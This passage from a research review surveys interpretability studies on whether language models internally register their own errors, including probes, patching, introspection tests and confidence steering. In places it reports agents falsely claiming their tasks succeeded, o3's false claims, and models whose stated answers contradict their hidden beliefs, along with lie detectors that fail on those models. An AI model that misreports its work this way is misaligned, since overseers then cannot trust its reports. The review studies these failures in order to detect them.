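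- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and survives rephrasing. If "Paris is in France" counts as true, "Paris is not in France" should count as false.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model draws on it in deciding what to write.

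In one of their examples of use, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers then push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

All four conditions come in degrees, and none is enough alone. For example, the probes that failed on negated sentences had passed an accuracy test. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method of Burns and colleagues, which looks for coherence without using labels, and their probes were only 50% to 57% accurate. Those probes had mostly learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation.

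Success signals in small models only partly meet these standards. The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues learned from trivia performed close to chance on school mathematics, which counts against uniformity. Bui and colleagues' code classifier did worse when only the prompt template changed, which counts against coherence. The evidence on use is mixed. Steering hardly improved Kaur and colleagues' agent, but when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues copied activations between paired cases, the models' decisions changed.

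Accuracy is harder to judge for agents because it is unclear which outcomes an agent should know. The fairest test would use runs in which the transcript already shows the failure.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether a model that registers an error in its context also reveals it in its answers. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. Each problem had a clean version and up to three versions in which one of the model's earlier turns contained a wrong result, for 1,400 chains in total. The five kinds of error were a result off by one, the wrong operation (such as 3 + 3 instead of 3 × 3), the wrong unit, a result ten times too large, and the wrong percentage (such as 80% instead of 20%). Later steps continued from the wrong value.

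They trained linear probes to distinguish chains with an error from chains without one, then tested whether the same probes predicted that the error would make the final answer wrong. They also tested six signals based on token probabilities.

| AUROC | Probe, detecting the error | Best token-probability signal, detecting the error | Probe, predicting a spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
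| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

What the models said gave almost no sign of whether they had succeeded. The four models without reasoning never hedged in 258 outputs each. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave answers clustered at the two ends of the scale. Goel and colleagues describe the error rates of the two groups as indistinguishable but don't report them. They call the overall pattern "knowing but not saying".

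Turning on reasoning left the probe's score unchanged but lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 27.9% to 1.2% on chains with an error. The average output with reasoning was about 90 tokens, which is very short for a reasoning model, so a length limit may have cut off the model's answers.

### Why detection doesn't predict failure

The probe detects errors by ranking chains with an error above clean chains. To predict failure, it has to rank the chains with an error by how likely they are to fail. But it was trained to give all of them a high score, so their scores provide little basis for ranking them. Goel and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that a signal lasting over several steps would predict failure better than a high peak, but neither predicted failure.

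An error in the context also doesn't determine the model's answer. The model may recompute the value from the question, or it may get the problem wrong for another reason. These models answered only 23% to 31% of the clean problems correctly, so in most cases there was no correct answer for the error to change. For Qwen3-4B without reasoning, accuracy was 29.1% on clean problems and 27.9% with a planted error, which match 25 and 24 correct answers out of 86. If the sample was 86 problems, at most 25 answers could have changed from correct to wrong, and the AUROC for predicting those changes would have a standard error of at least 0.07.

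Goel and colleagues also don't report training a probe to predict failure. They show that the direction that detects planted errors doesn't predict spoiled answers, but the activations might still contain other information that does.

On the most generous reading, these models know that a value in their context is wrong, which is different from knowing that their answer is wrong. Similarly, an agent whose activations contain a signal that a command failed may go on to fix the problem, so that signal would not show that the agent knew its run would fail.

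### Surface cues

The probe may be detecting surface differences between the texts rather than errors. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the altered texts differ from the clean ones in the wrong value itself, so its digits, units, size and length partly reveal which texts were altered. A classifier that can't do arithmetic could pick out an answer given in hours when the others are in minutes.

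Goel and colleagues ran two checks on the probe. Holding out whole problems from training changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Training on four kinds of error and testing on the fifth gave AUROCs of 0.916 to 1.00, with perfect scores for wrong units and for results ten times too large. The lowest score was for results off by one, which are the hardest to spot from the text. Goel and colleagues take the probe's success on these errors as their best evidence that it detects errors in general.

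Results that are off by one may still look different from correct ones. The program drew prices, rates and percentages from fixed lists, so correct results may often be round numbers, and adding one would make them less round.

Another result in the paper strengthens the objection. A probe at layer 0 had an AUROC of about 0.91 when the activations were averaged over all tokens. Layer 0 contains only the word vectors, before the model has computed anything, so their average is roughly a summary of which words and digits the text contains. Most of the difference between the two kinds of chain is therefore visible in the vocabulary.

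The researchers conclude that the signal comes from computation because a probe on the last token is at chance at layer 0 and improves by about 0.4 after one layer. But if both versions of a prompt end with the same token, its vector at layer 0 can't distinguish them, and one layer of attention is enough to bring in digits from earlier in the text.

A classifier trained on the text alone would help settle this. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether benchmark questions were in a model's training data, requires two controls, one with random labels and one with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of texts. Goel and colleagues' surface signals all come from token probabilities, so none of them tests what a classifier could learn from the text alone.

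### What the corrections rescued and broke

Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger corrections while the model worked. When the probe's score passed a threshold, they added an instruction to recheck the work, had the model redo the previous step, or sampled four versions of the current step and kept the one with the lowest error score. The table shows how many wrong answers each correction fixed and how many right answers it made wrong, for 65 chains with Qwen2.5-3B.

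| Planted error | Chains | Check again: rescued / broken | Redo the step: rescued / broken | Sample four: rescued / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Off by one | 13 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 0 |
| Ten times too large | 9 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong operation | 16 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| Wrong percentage | 11 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 4 | 0 / 1 |
| All | 65 | 0 / 0 | 21 / 16 | 4 / 1 |

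According to the paper's abstract, the instruction to check again broke about as many answers as it rescued, but in this table it changed nothing. Redoing the step helped with wrong units, but for the other errors it rescued 14 answers and broke 15, which looks like the effect of giving an unreliable model another try. Sampling four versions broke only one answer here and none on Llama-3.1-8B, where it rescued four, but it used about ten times as much computation.

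These results don't show that the probe is useful for deciding when to redo a step. Every chain in the table has a planted error, and the probe's score passed the threshold on 96% to 100% of such chains, so using the probe was nearly the same as always redoing the step. The results also don't include a comparison with keeping one of the four samples at random.

Redoing the step gave some evidence about whether the model uses the information. Afterwards, the probe's score passed the threshold in only 32% to 39% of chains, but accuracy did not rise in proportion. The wrong value was often gone while the answer was still wrong, so the error the probe detected was probably not the main cause of the wrong answers. Goel and colleagues state that they show the signal can be decoded, not that the model relies on it.

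### Asking models about their own states

Some researchers have concluded that models can report on their own activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reexamined the evidence by testing whether the models needed access to their activations to succeed.

One of the original experiments used short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or that you hate her. Researchers trained a classifier on a model's activations to detect wrongdoing, and labeled each sentence according to the classifier's score. The model then saw examples of labeled sentences and had to predict the label of a new one. Success could mean that the model was monitoring its activations, but the labels also largely indicate whether the action was wrong, which the model can judge by reading the sentence.

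Singh and colleagues shuffled the wrongdoing labels before training the classifier, so that its scores no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. In another version, the labels came from the direction along which the activations vary most. A linear classifier trained on the average word vectors of the input predicted these labels about as well as the models did.

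A second experiment used prompts that contradicted what the model had learned, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict, in three categories, how strongly its activations favored each answer. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the word vectors of the names involved.

| Accuracy | Model's own prediction | Classifier on the country and the false answer | Always the most common category |
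|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, learned answer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompt's answer | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompt's answer | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, because the researchers set aside 450 examples to train them but gave the models only 30 in their prompts. But the models' own predictions were poor, and for the prompt's answer neither method beat always guessing the most common category.

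In the third experiment, an Anthropic researcher added the direction for a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought, which it sometimes did. Outsiders can't repeat this on Claude, so Singh and colleagues used open models. They also added a condition that changed only the prompt, by telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B reported injected thoughts in this condition too. When asked to choose between a changed prompt, changed activations and no change, it performed near chance. It may have detected that something was odd without detecting whether the cause was in its prompt or its activations.

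These results show that the original experiments could succeed without introspection. They don't show that models lack it, because a direction learned from shuffled labels is arbitrary, and a model might be able to report meaningful states but not arbitrary ones.

Singh and colleagues also argue that privileged knowledge would not be enough for introspection. A model computes everything from its activations, including whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. In the strong sense, introspection needs a separate process that monitors this computation, and they think behavior alone can't show that such a process exists.

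An agent can know that it failed without introspection, for example from an error message. But if it correctly answers a later question about whether its task succeeded, that is only limited evidence that it knew the answer when it wrote its closing message. The question starts a new computation over the transcript, which may lead the agent to a conclusion it had not reached earlier.

### Whether a reading carries over

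A probe for what a model believes should also work when the belief arises in a new way. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tests this on 13 reasoning models whose hidden beliefs contradict what they say. Cooney verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and showed that they carried over to new tasks.

In ordinary tests, where a prompt induces the model to lie, lie detectors worked better on more capable models. These tests covered 31 open models, the largest with a trillion weights. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse. Only a language model that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the beliefs had been selected for being visible in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

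Success probes also need to work across tasks, because researchers train them on one set of tasks and would use them on others. Stability within a run matters too. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some beliefs should persist through a conversation unless new information overturns them, but they leave open whether to require this. If a signal of failure appears when a test fails but is gone by the time the agent writes its report, it's hard to say that the agent knew of the failure while writing.

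### Why training a model to report is hard

If a model represents its failures, developers could try to train it to report them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyze this approach mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the agent's own model of the world. An ideally capable agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding correct answers looks promising.

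The difficulty is with cases the evaluator can't judge. In one of their examples, a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an agent learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the agent could learn either to recognize correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. Both would fit the training data, but they give different answers on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

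Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every ideally capable agent ends up reproducing the evaluator's judgement. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training that doesn't favor one equally successful agent over another may still produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. The second result shows only that this can happen, and real agents are not ideally capable. Still, the first result resembles OpenAI's finding about the graders behind its o3 model's false claims.

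The second result applies to training that depends only on the agent's behavior, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from methods that examine a model's internals. A success probe could provide such feedback only if it detected what the agent represents. If it had learned which tasks the agent tends to fail, training on its scores would reward the agent for predicting the probe's output.

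Their proofs also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. An agent might represent whether the visible tests pass but not whether the code does what the user wanted. It would then have no belief about whether the task succeeded, so it would be unclear what an honest answer to that question would be.

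## How a model produces the confidence it states

A probe might give an agent's run a 10% chance of success while the agent states 90%. The agent has suppressed the probe's signal only if that signal would otherwise have affected the stated number. If the model computes the number from something else, it can leave the signal out without concealing anything.

There are three main accounts of what a stated confidence reflects, and each predicts something different.

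| Account | What the number reflects | What experiments should find |
|---|---|---|
| Lossy readout | An internal judgement of the answer, part of which never reaches the words | Activations predict errors better than the number does, and changing the judgement changes the number |
| Commitment | How ready the model is to stand by its answer | The number predicts whether the model keeps its answer better than whether the answer is right |
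| Habit | How confidence is usually expressed in the training data | The number depends heavily on the wording and format of the question |

All three can be partly true of the same model. Nearly all the experiments use single questions, most of them trivia, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

### A judgement stored next to the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues studied when Gemma 3 27B computes its confidence. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for choosing one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon, after which the model wrote its class. The model could compute its confidence at the colon from the question and answer, or compute it just after the answer and retrieve it at the colon. Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens,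 so the activation at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow.

The main tool was activation patching, which runs a model on a normal input and a damaged one, then copies a single activation from the normal run into the damaged run. If this restores the normal output, that activation carries enough information to produce it.

The researchers damaged the input by replacing the word vectors of the answer with averages from 100 other trials, and stated confidence fell to the lowest class. Copying back the original activation at the line break, in layer 25 of 62, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. If confidence had dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, for example, this would bring it back to about 0.27. Copying the activation at the next token recovered nothing (−1.4%). Copying it at the colon recovered nearly all of the lost confidence, but only after layer 30, as expected, since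 the model computes its next word from the activation there.

Patching might have restored only the content of the answer, not a judgement about it, so the researchers also swapped line-break activations between questions. Replacing the activation from a confidently answered question with one from a low-confidence question lowered the model's stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions of similar confidence had smaller effects, although they changed the content just as much.

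The researchers traced part of the route to the stated confidence by blocking attention between tokens. When they stopped the colon from attending to the question and answer, the stated confidence changed in about 10% of trials, no more than when they blocked attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed it in about 21% of trials with a short prompt but had no effect with a long one, probably because the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between.

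The researchers consider this retrieval the dominant route. Recovering a quarter of the confidence shows that the route exists, but is weaker evidence that it dominates. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching the line break also restored confidence, but erasing the activation there did no damage, apparently because the same information was spread over the end of the reasoning. An agent's run is much longer, so a stored judgement of the run may be harder to locate.

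The stored judgement is also more than a summary of token probabilities. Six such summaries together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the model's activations at the line break explained a further 38%. A number produced this way comes from an evaluation of the answer, which is evidence against the view that the model states its confidence purely out of habit.

### What doesn't reach the number

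*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the stored judgement contains more information than the confidence the model states. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and gave its confidence in each answer. The model then saw each answer again, judged whether it was correct, and answered the question a second time.

A probe on the line-break activation predicted the model's yes-or-no verdict before the model had read the request for a verdict. Among wrong answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of observable signals, which included stated confidence. Patching the same activation into a damaged run restored about 74% of the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

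This fits the lossy readout account, but the probe was predicting the model's verdict on its own answers, and that verdict was often wrong. The model approved 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. For the wrong answers it approved, the stored judgement was mostly favourable, so the model's stated confidence was not leaving out an internal judgement that they were wrong. The model rejected the other third of its wrong answers when asked, and it had already stated lower confidence in those.

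The probe also picked up some information that was missing from all of the model's outputs. The model changed 856 of its wrong answers, and the probe predicted which changes would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the observable signals were at chance (0.475). In Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 0.774 and 0.568. The model's stated confidence therefore leaves out some information, but much of it is about what the model will conclude or which mistakes it can correct.

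### Correctness or commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared a model's stated confidence with two outcomes, whether its answer was correct and whether it later committed to that answer. The model first answered a question and gave its confidence, without being told there would be a later step. It then saw its answer and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain and reply "I don't know".

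The experiment covered four models answering without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and four with it (Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode). Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted the decision to commit better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format. For the models' token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

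A difference like this doesn't prove that stated confidence measures commitment. Stated confidence could be a poor estimate of correctness, with the model committing whenever it is above 50%. It would then predict the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but might predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.65.

To deal with this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that could be predicted from token probabilities, which tracked correctness better than stated confidence did. For example, if answers with a token probability of 0.9 usually have a stated confidence of 80%, an answer stated at 95% has a remainder of +15 points. The table shows the results for the models without reasoning on two question sets, using the ten confidence classes.

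| | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness (range) | 0.53–0.65 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Lead in predicting the decision over correctness (median) | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Remainder, AUROC for correctness (median) | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Remainder, AUROC for the decision (median) | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The remaining part of stated confidence still predicts the decision but no longer predicts correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is not just a noisy estimate of correctness, because noise should predict neither the decision nor correctness. But if the model bases its decision on the noisy estimate, the noise also affects the decision, so the remaining part would still predict it. The analysis shows that stated confidence and the later decision share something other than evidence of correctness. That could be a readiness to stand by the answer or a mistaken belief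 that it is right. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of one's own correctness can still count as confidence.

The activations of Gemma 4 31B show the same pattern. Kumaran trained two probes on activations at the position just after the answer, before the model saw the request to commit or abstain. One predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, about 0.12 higher than the model's confidence signals combined. The other predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66, which the combined signals matched. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles. So in this model, the activations added information about whether the model would commit to its answer, but hardly any about whether the answer was right, beyond what the confidence signals already gave.

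Steering experiments support a causal link between an internal confidence signal and abstention. Kumaran took the direction that separates high from low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along this direction made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

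Models are also more overconfident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, which should add up to 100%. The totals ranged from roughly 198% to 315% when the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, and from 135% to 243% when it presented each as the user's.

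### Components that raise the number

*Wired for Overconfidence* looked for the parts of a network that raise stated confidence after a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B each answered factual questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers then replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one and measured how much the model's preference for high numbers changed. They defined this preference as the average logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of six numbers from 70 to 99, minus the average logit of six numbers from 0 to 30.

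They selected the cases where the true answer sharply lowered this preference and estimated how much each component contributed to the change. In Qwen, the main contributors were almost all MLP blocks in layers 24 to 35 of 36, and eight of the top ten were the same on all three question sets. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections between components, out of more than half a million, removed 74% to 79% of the preference in the four settings they tested.

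One control is directly relevant to the commitment account. The model had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The researchers tried four kinds of replacement and averaged the effect over many questions.

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
| True answer, reworded | political leader | −8.24 |
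| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Any answer other than the model's own lowered its confidence by about the same amount, whether or not it was true, so the components seem to respond to the answer that the model chose. However, these cases were selected because the model preferred its own wrong answer to the true one. In other cases the true answer raised confidence, and the researchers found a different set of components, with no overlap between the top ten in each set. Small models may therefore use one set of components to respond to truth and another to favor their own answers.

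The researchers also steered the top ten components to reduce overconfidence. On NQOpen, a set of questions that people typed into Google, this cut the ECE from 0.551 to 0.103 for Qwen and from 0.507 to 0.088 for Llama. But both models answered only about 20% of these questions correctly, so stating 20% confidence every time would give a Brier score of about 0.16. The steered models scored 0.159 and 0.199. Steering lowered the stated confidence without making it much more useful for telling which answers were wrong.

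### Habits of wording

If stated confidence follows learned habits, it should depend heavily on how researchers ask for it. In the same experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, inserting the true answer lowered the preference for high numbers by 10.6 with the prompt "How certain are you that it is correct?" and by 3.4 with "How likely is it that your answer is accurate?"

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) held the answer fixed and varied only the wording of the request for confidence. Equivalent prompts changed the stated confidence enough to alter threshold-based decisions, such as which answers a person should check. The response format can matter even more. The model in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to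 give a number. When giving a number, it tended to choose 5, meaning "certain", regardless of the case.

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace models' stated confidence back to their training data, using models whose training data is public. For each question, they retrieved ten training texts similar to the question and answer, and ten similar to the request for a confidence figure and the reply. They then estimated how much each text influenced the stated confidence by comparing gradients, which describe how training on a text would change the model.

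Texts about the subject won 59% of the pairwise comparisons in OLMo2-7B and 54% in OLMo-7B, but 44% in OLMo2-13B. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

The evidence for this is thin. Xia and colleagues found the texts by word overlap, so they may have missed relevant ones with different wording. Their claim about size depends on a single 13-billion-parameter model. The results also hardly changed when they left the confidence figure out of the calculation. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that the method measures influence on the whole exchange more than on the stated confidence.

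Habit probably sets the usual level of a model's stated confidence and how much it varies. But habit can't be the whole explanation, because swapping activations in Gemma changed the stated confidence while the wording stayed the same.

### Judging a task and carrying it out

A model may also judge a task before starting it, and that judgement need not affect its work. In *Confidence is Not Competence*, Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token of a problem to predict whether the model would solve it. They used Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, and matched 423 solved problems with 423 unsolved ones by length and topic. The probes were 70% to 75% accurate, and non-linear probes did no better than linear ones.

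They then steered the models along the probe's direction on problems that the probe predicted they would fail. On hard mathematics problems, the probe's estimate of success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but accuracy stayed at 8.4%. On logic, coding and planning problems, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Steering in the opposite direction on solvable problems had no effect on performance either.

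The probe's estimate had to jump, because adding α times the probe's weight vector w to an activation raises the probe's raw score by α‖w‖², regardless of how the change affects the model. The informative result is that accuracy didn't change. A simple explanation is that expecting to solve a problem doesn't supply a method for solving it.

Sanyal and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the null result. They use the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², to estimate how many directions the activations use, where each λ is the variance along one principal component. If the variance is spread equally over ten directions, the ratio is 10. The ratio was 34 to 44 for activations at the end of the problem and 16 to 18 during the solution, and they conclude that separate systems assess and execute. These measurements don't establish that the difference in geometry caused the null result.

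Despite the paper's title, the "confidence" it measures is a probe's output, and the researchers never asked the models how confident they were. The experiment therefore shows that this early signal doesn't control the work, but not whether it influences a later report. An agent takes many steps between reading the task and reporting on it. A probe on the task description could predict failure accurately while the closing report depends on activations that formed after the last command. A mismatch between the probe and the report would then be weak evidence about whether the report is faithful to what the model had computed by the time it wrote it.

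### The accounts applied to agents

Agents seldom state their confidence as a number in their closing messages, but the accounts still make different predictions about those messages. If an agent has formed a judgement but fails to report it, asking directly should often bring it out. The fresh judge in RUIBench caught most of Codex's false claims, which fits this prediction but doesn't show that the working agent had already formed the judgement.

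On the commitment account, an agent should be more lenient towards work it has just done than towards the same work by someone else. Kaddour and colleagues' comparison of coding agents is weak evidence against this, because the reviewers were separate agents that hadn't written the patches. Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own, but both reviewers rated GPT's patches higher, in line with GPT's higher success rate. A better test would ask the agent that wrote a patch to rate it twice, once as its own work and once with the prompt attributing it to another agent.

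If the habit account is right, the reporting format changes how often agents claim success. That could be why GPT-6 Astra claimed success after far fewer of its failures in CodeActionBench than in RUIBench, but the benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their reporting formats. Running the same agent on the same tasks with both formats would show whether the format makes a difference, and would not require access to the model's activations.

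## Bringing stated uncertainty into line with internal uncertainty

If a model's activations contain information that its words leave out, researchers might be able to correct the words without teaching the model anything new. They can steer the activations while the model writes, or train the model to state a different confidence. Both methods can greatly reduce overconfidence, but it is less clear whether they also help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Nearly all the experiments cover only question answering.

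### Uncertainty in wording and in meaning

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define verbal uncertainty by its effect on a listener. For a question C, an answer U and the claim P that the answer makes, it is

VU(U | C) = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where Pr(P | U, C) is the probability a listener would give the claim after hearing the answer. "Bournemouth" and "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" make the same claim, but the second leaves a listener less sure of it. In practice, Ji and colleagues had another language model score how decisive each answer sounded, and averaged the scores over several answers to the same question.

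Semantic uncertainty is how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. To compute semantic entropy, the usual measure, researchers sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate −Σ p ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. With ten answers, the entropy is 0 if all of them name Bournemouth and 0.69 if five name Bournemouth and five name Reading.

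Semantic entropy comes from a model's outputs, but a probe can estimate it from the activations before the model answers. Semantic entropy can be low even when the model is wrong or uncertain. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times or says "I don't know" ten times.

### A direction for hedging

Ji and colleagues looked for verbal uncertainty in the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They asked the models trivia questions, using a prompt that told them to hedge when unsure, and picked the questions with the most and the least hedged answers. At each layer, they saved the activation at the last token of each question, subtracted the average for the confidently answered questions from the average for the hedged ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction r.

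Adding a multiple of the direction r while a model writes makes its answers more hedged, and subtracting it makes them more assertive. The directions from three question sets were similar in the middle and later layers, and the one from TriviaQA also changed how much the model hedged on the other two sets.

Hedging correlated only loosely with semantic uncertainty, at an average of 0.28 to 0.34 for the three small models and 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B. For Llama 3.1 8B the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, a set of questions about particular people, places and works. Part of that mismatch is due to how semantic uncertainty was measured. Llama consistently declined to answer 31% of the PopQA questions, compared with 1.4% on TriviaQA, and a consistent refusal has high verbal uncertainty but no semantic entropy.

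Ji and colleagues then used semantic and verbal uncertainty to predict hallucinations, which they define as wrong answers that aren't refusals. Combining the two gave a higher AUROC than semantic uncertainty alone for all nine pairs of model and question set, by 0.005 to 0.22. The combination beat the better of the two individual measures by at most 0.045, and did slightly worse in one case. Verbal uncertainty also has a built-in advantage in this test, because refusals are maximally hedged and never count as hallucinations.

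### What steering the wording changes

To correct the mismatch, Ji and colleagues steered each answer by an amount that depends on its question:

h ← h + α · r, where α = clip(SU − VU, 0, α_max)

SU is semantic uncertainty rescaled from 0 to 1, and clip keeps α between 0 and a fixed maximum. For a question with an SU of 0.8 and a VU of 0.1, α is 0.7, if the maximum allows it. With an SU of 0.2 and a VU of 0.6, α is 0, so the method can add hedging but never removes it. They steered only answers their detector had flagged as likely hallucinations.

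| Average over three question sets | Confident errors | All errors | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

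Confident errors fell by about 30% on average, and the models gave one to two fewer correct answers per 100 questions. Ji and colleagues wanted the models to hedge rather than refuse, but for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, about two thirds of the reduction came from wrong answers turning into refusals. On PopQA, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 15.4% to 43.6%.

The wording became more informative. In Mistral, average verbal uncertainty rose from 0.20 to 0.50 for wrong answers and from 0.06 to 0.10 for right answers. The other models changed in the same direction but by less.

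A control experiment on Llama 3.1 8B shows that some of the benefit does not depend on the hedging direction. On TriviaQA, adding random vectors of similar size to the same flagged answers cut confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, almost as low as the 19.0% reached with the hedging direction. The hedging direction did clearly better on the other two datasets. On NQ-Open, for example, it cut confident errors from 40.2% to 26.2%, while random vectors cut them to 35.2%.

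The method also takes a lot of computation, because measuring semantic uncertainty requires ten extra answers per question. When Ji and colleagues replaced this sampling with probes, confident errors on TriviaQA fell by only one point, to 22.3%, but on NQ-Open they still fell to 28.5%.

### Accuracy and stated confidence in separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, did a similar experiment with numerical confidence instead of hedges. They used three prompts, which asked the model to solve a problem, to say how confident it was that it could solve it, or to do both (the joint prompt). They measured the model's accuracy on each question by having it answer 50 times, then fitted linear probes to predict this accuracy and the stated confidence.

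Miao and Ungar found that probes on Qwen2.5-7B before instruction tuning explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence (test R² of 0.55 and 0.85). The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but fails to use it.

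A cosine near zero between two probe directions is weak evidence that the probes carry different information. Vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular even when chosen at random, and perpendicular probes can still carry the same information. For example, if one probe uses only the first number in an activation and the other uses only the second, their directions are perpendicular, but their scores agree perfectly on the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3).

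Miao and Ungar therefore also compared ten directions for each quantity. Removing all ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96% of its R², and removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99%. The strongest correlation they found between the two sets of scores was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. The two signals are mostly separate in this model, but they overlap.

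The relationship between the accuracy and confidence directions also depended on the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed the directions from differences between group averages instead of probe weights. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine of up to +0.26 at layer 21. When it had to rate and solve in one pass, the cosine was negative in every layer, reaching −0.63 at layer 15. These extremes come from different layers, so the change within any one layer is probably smaller than the gap between them.

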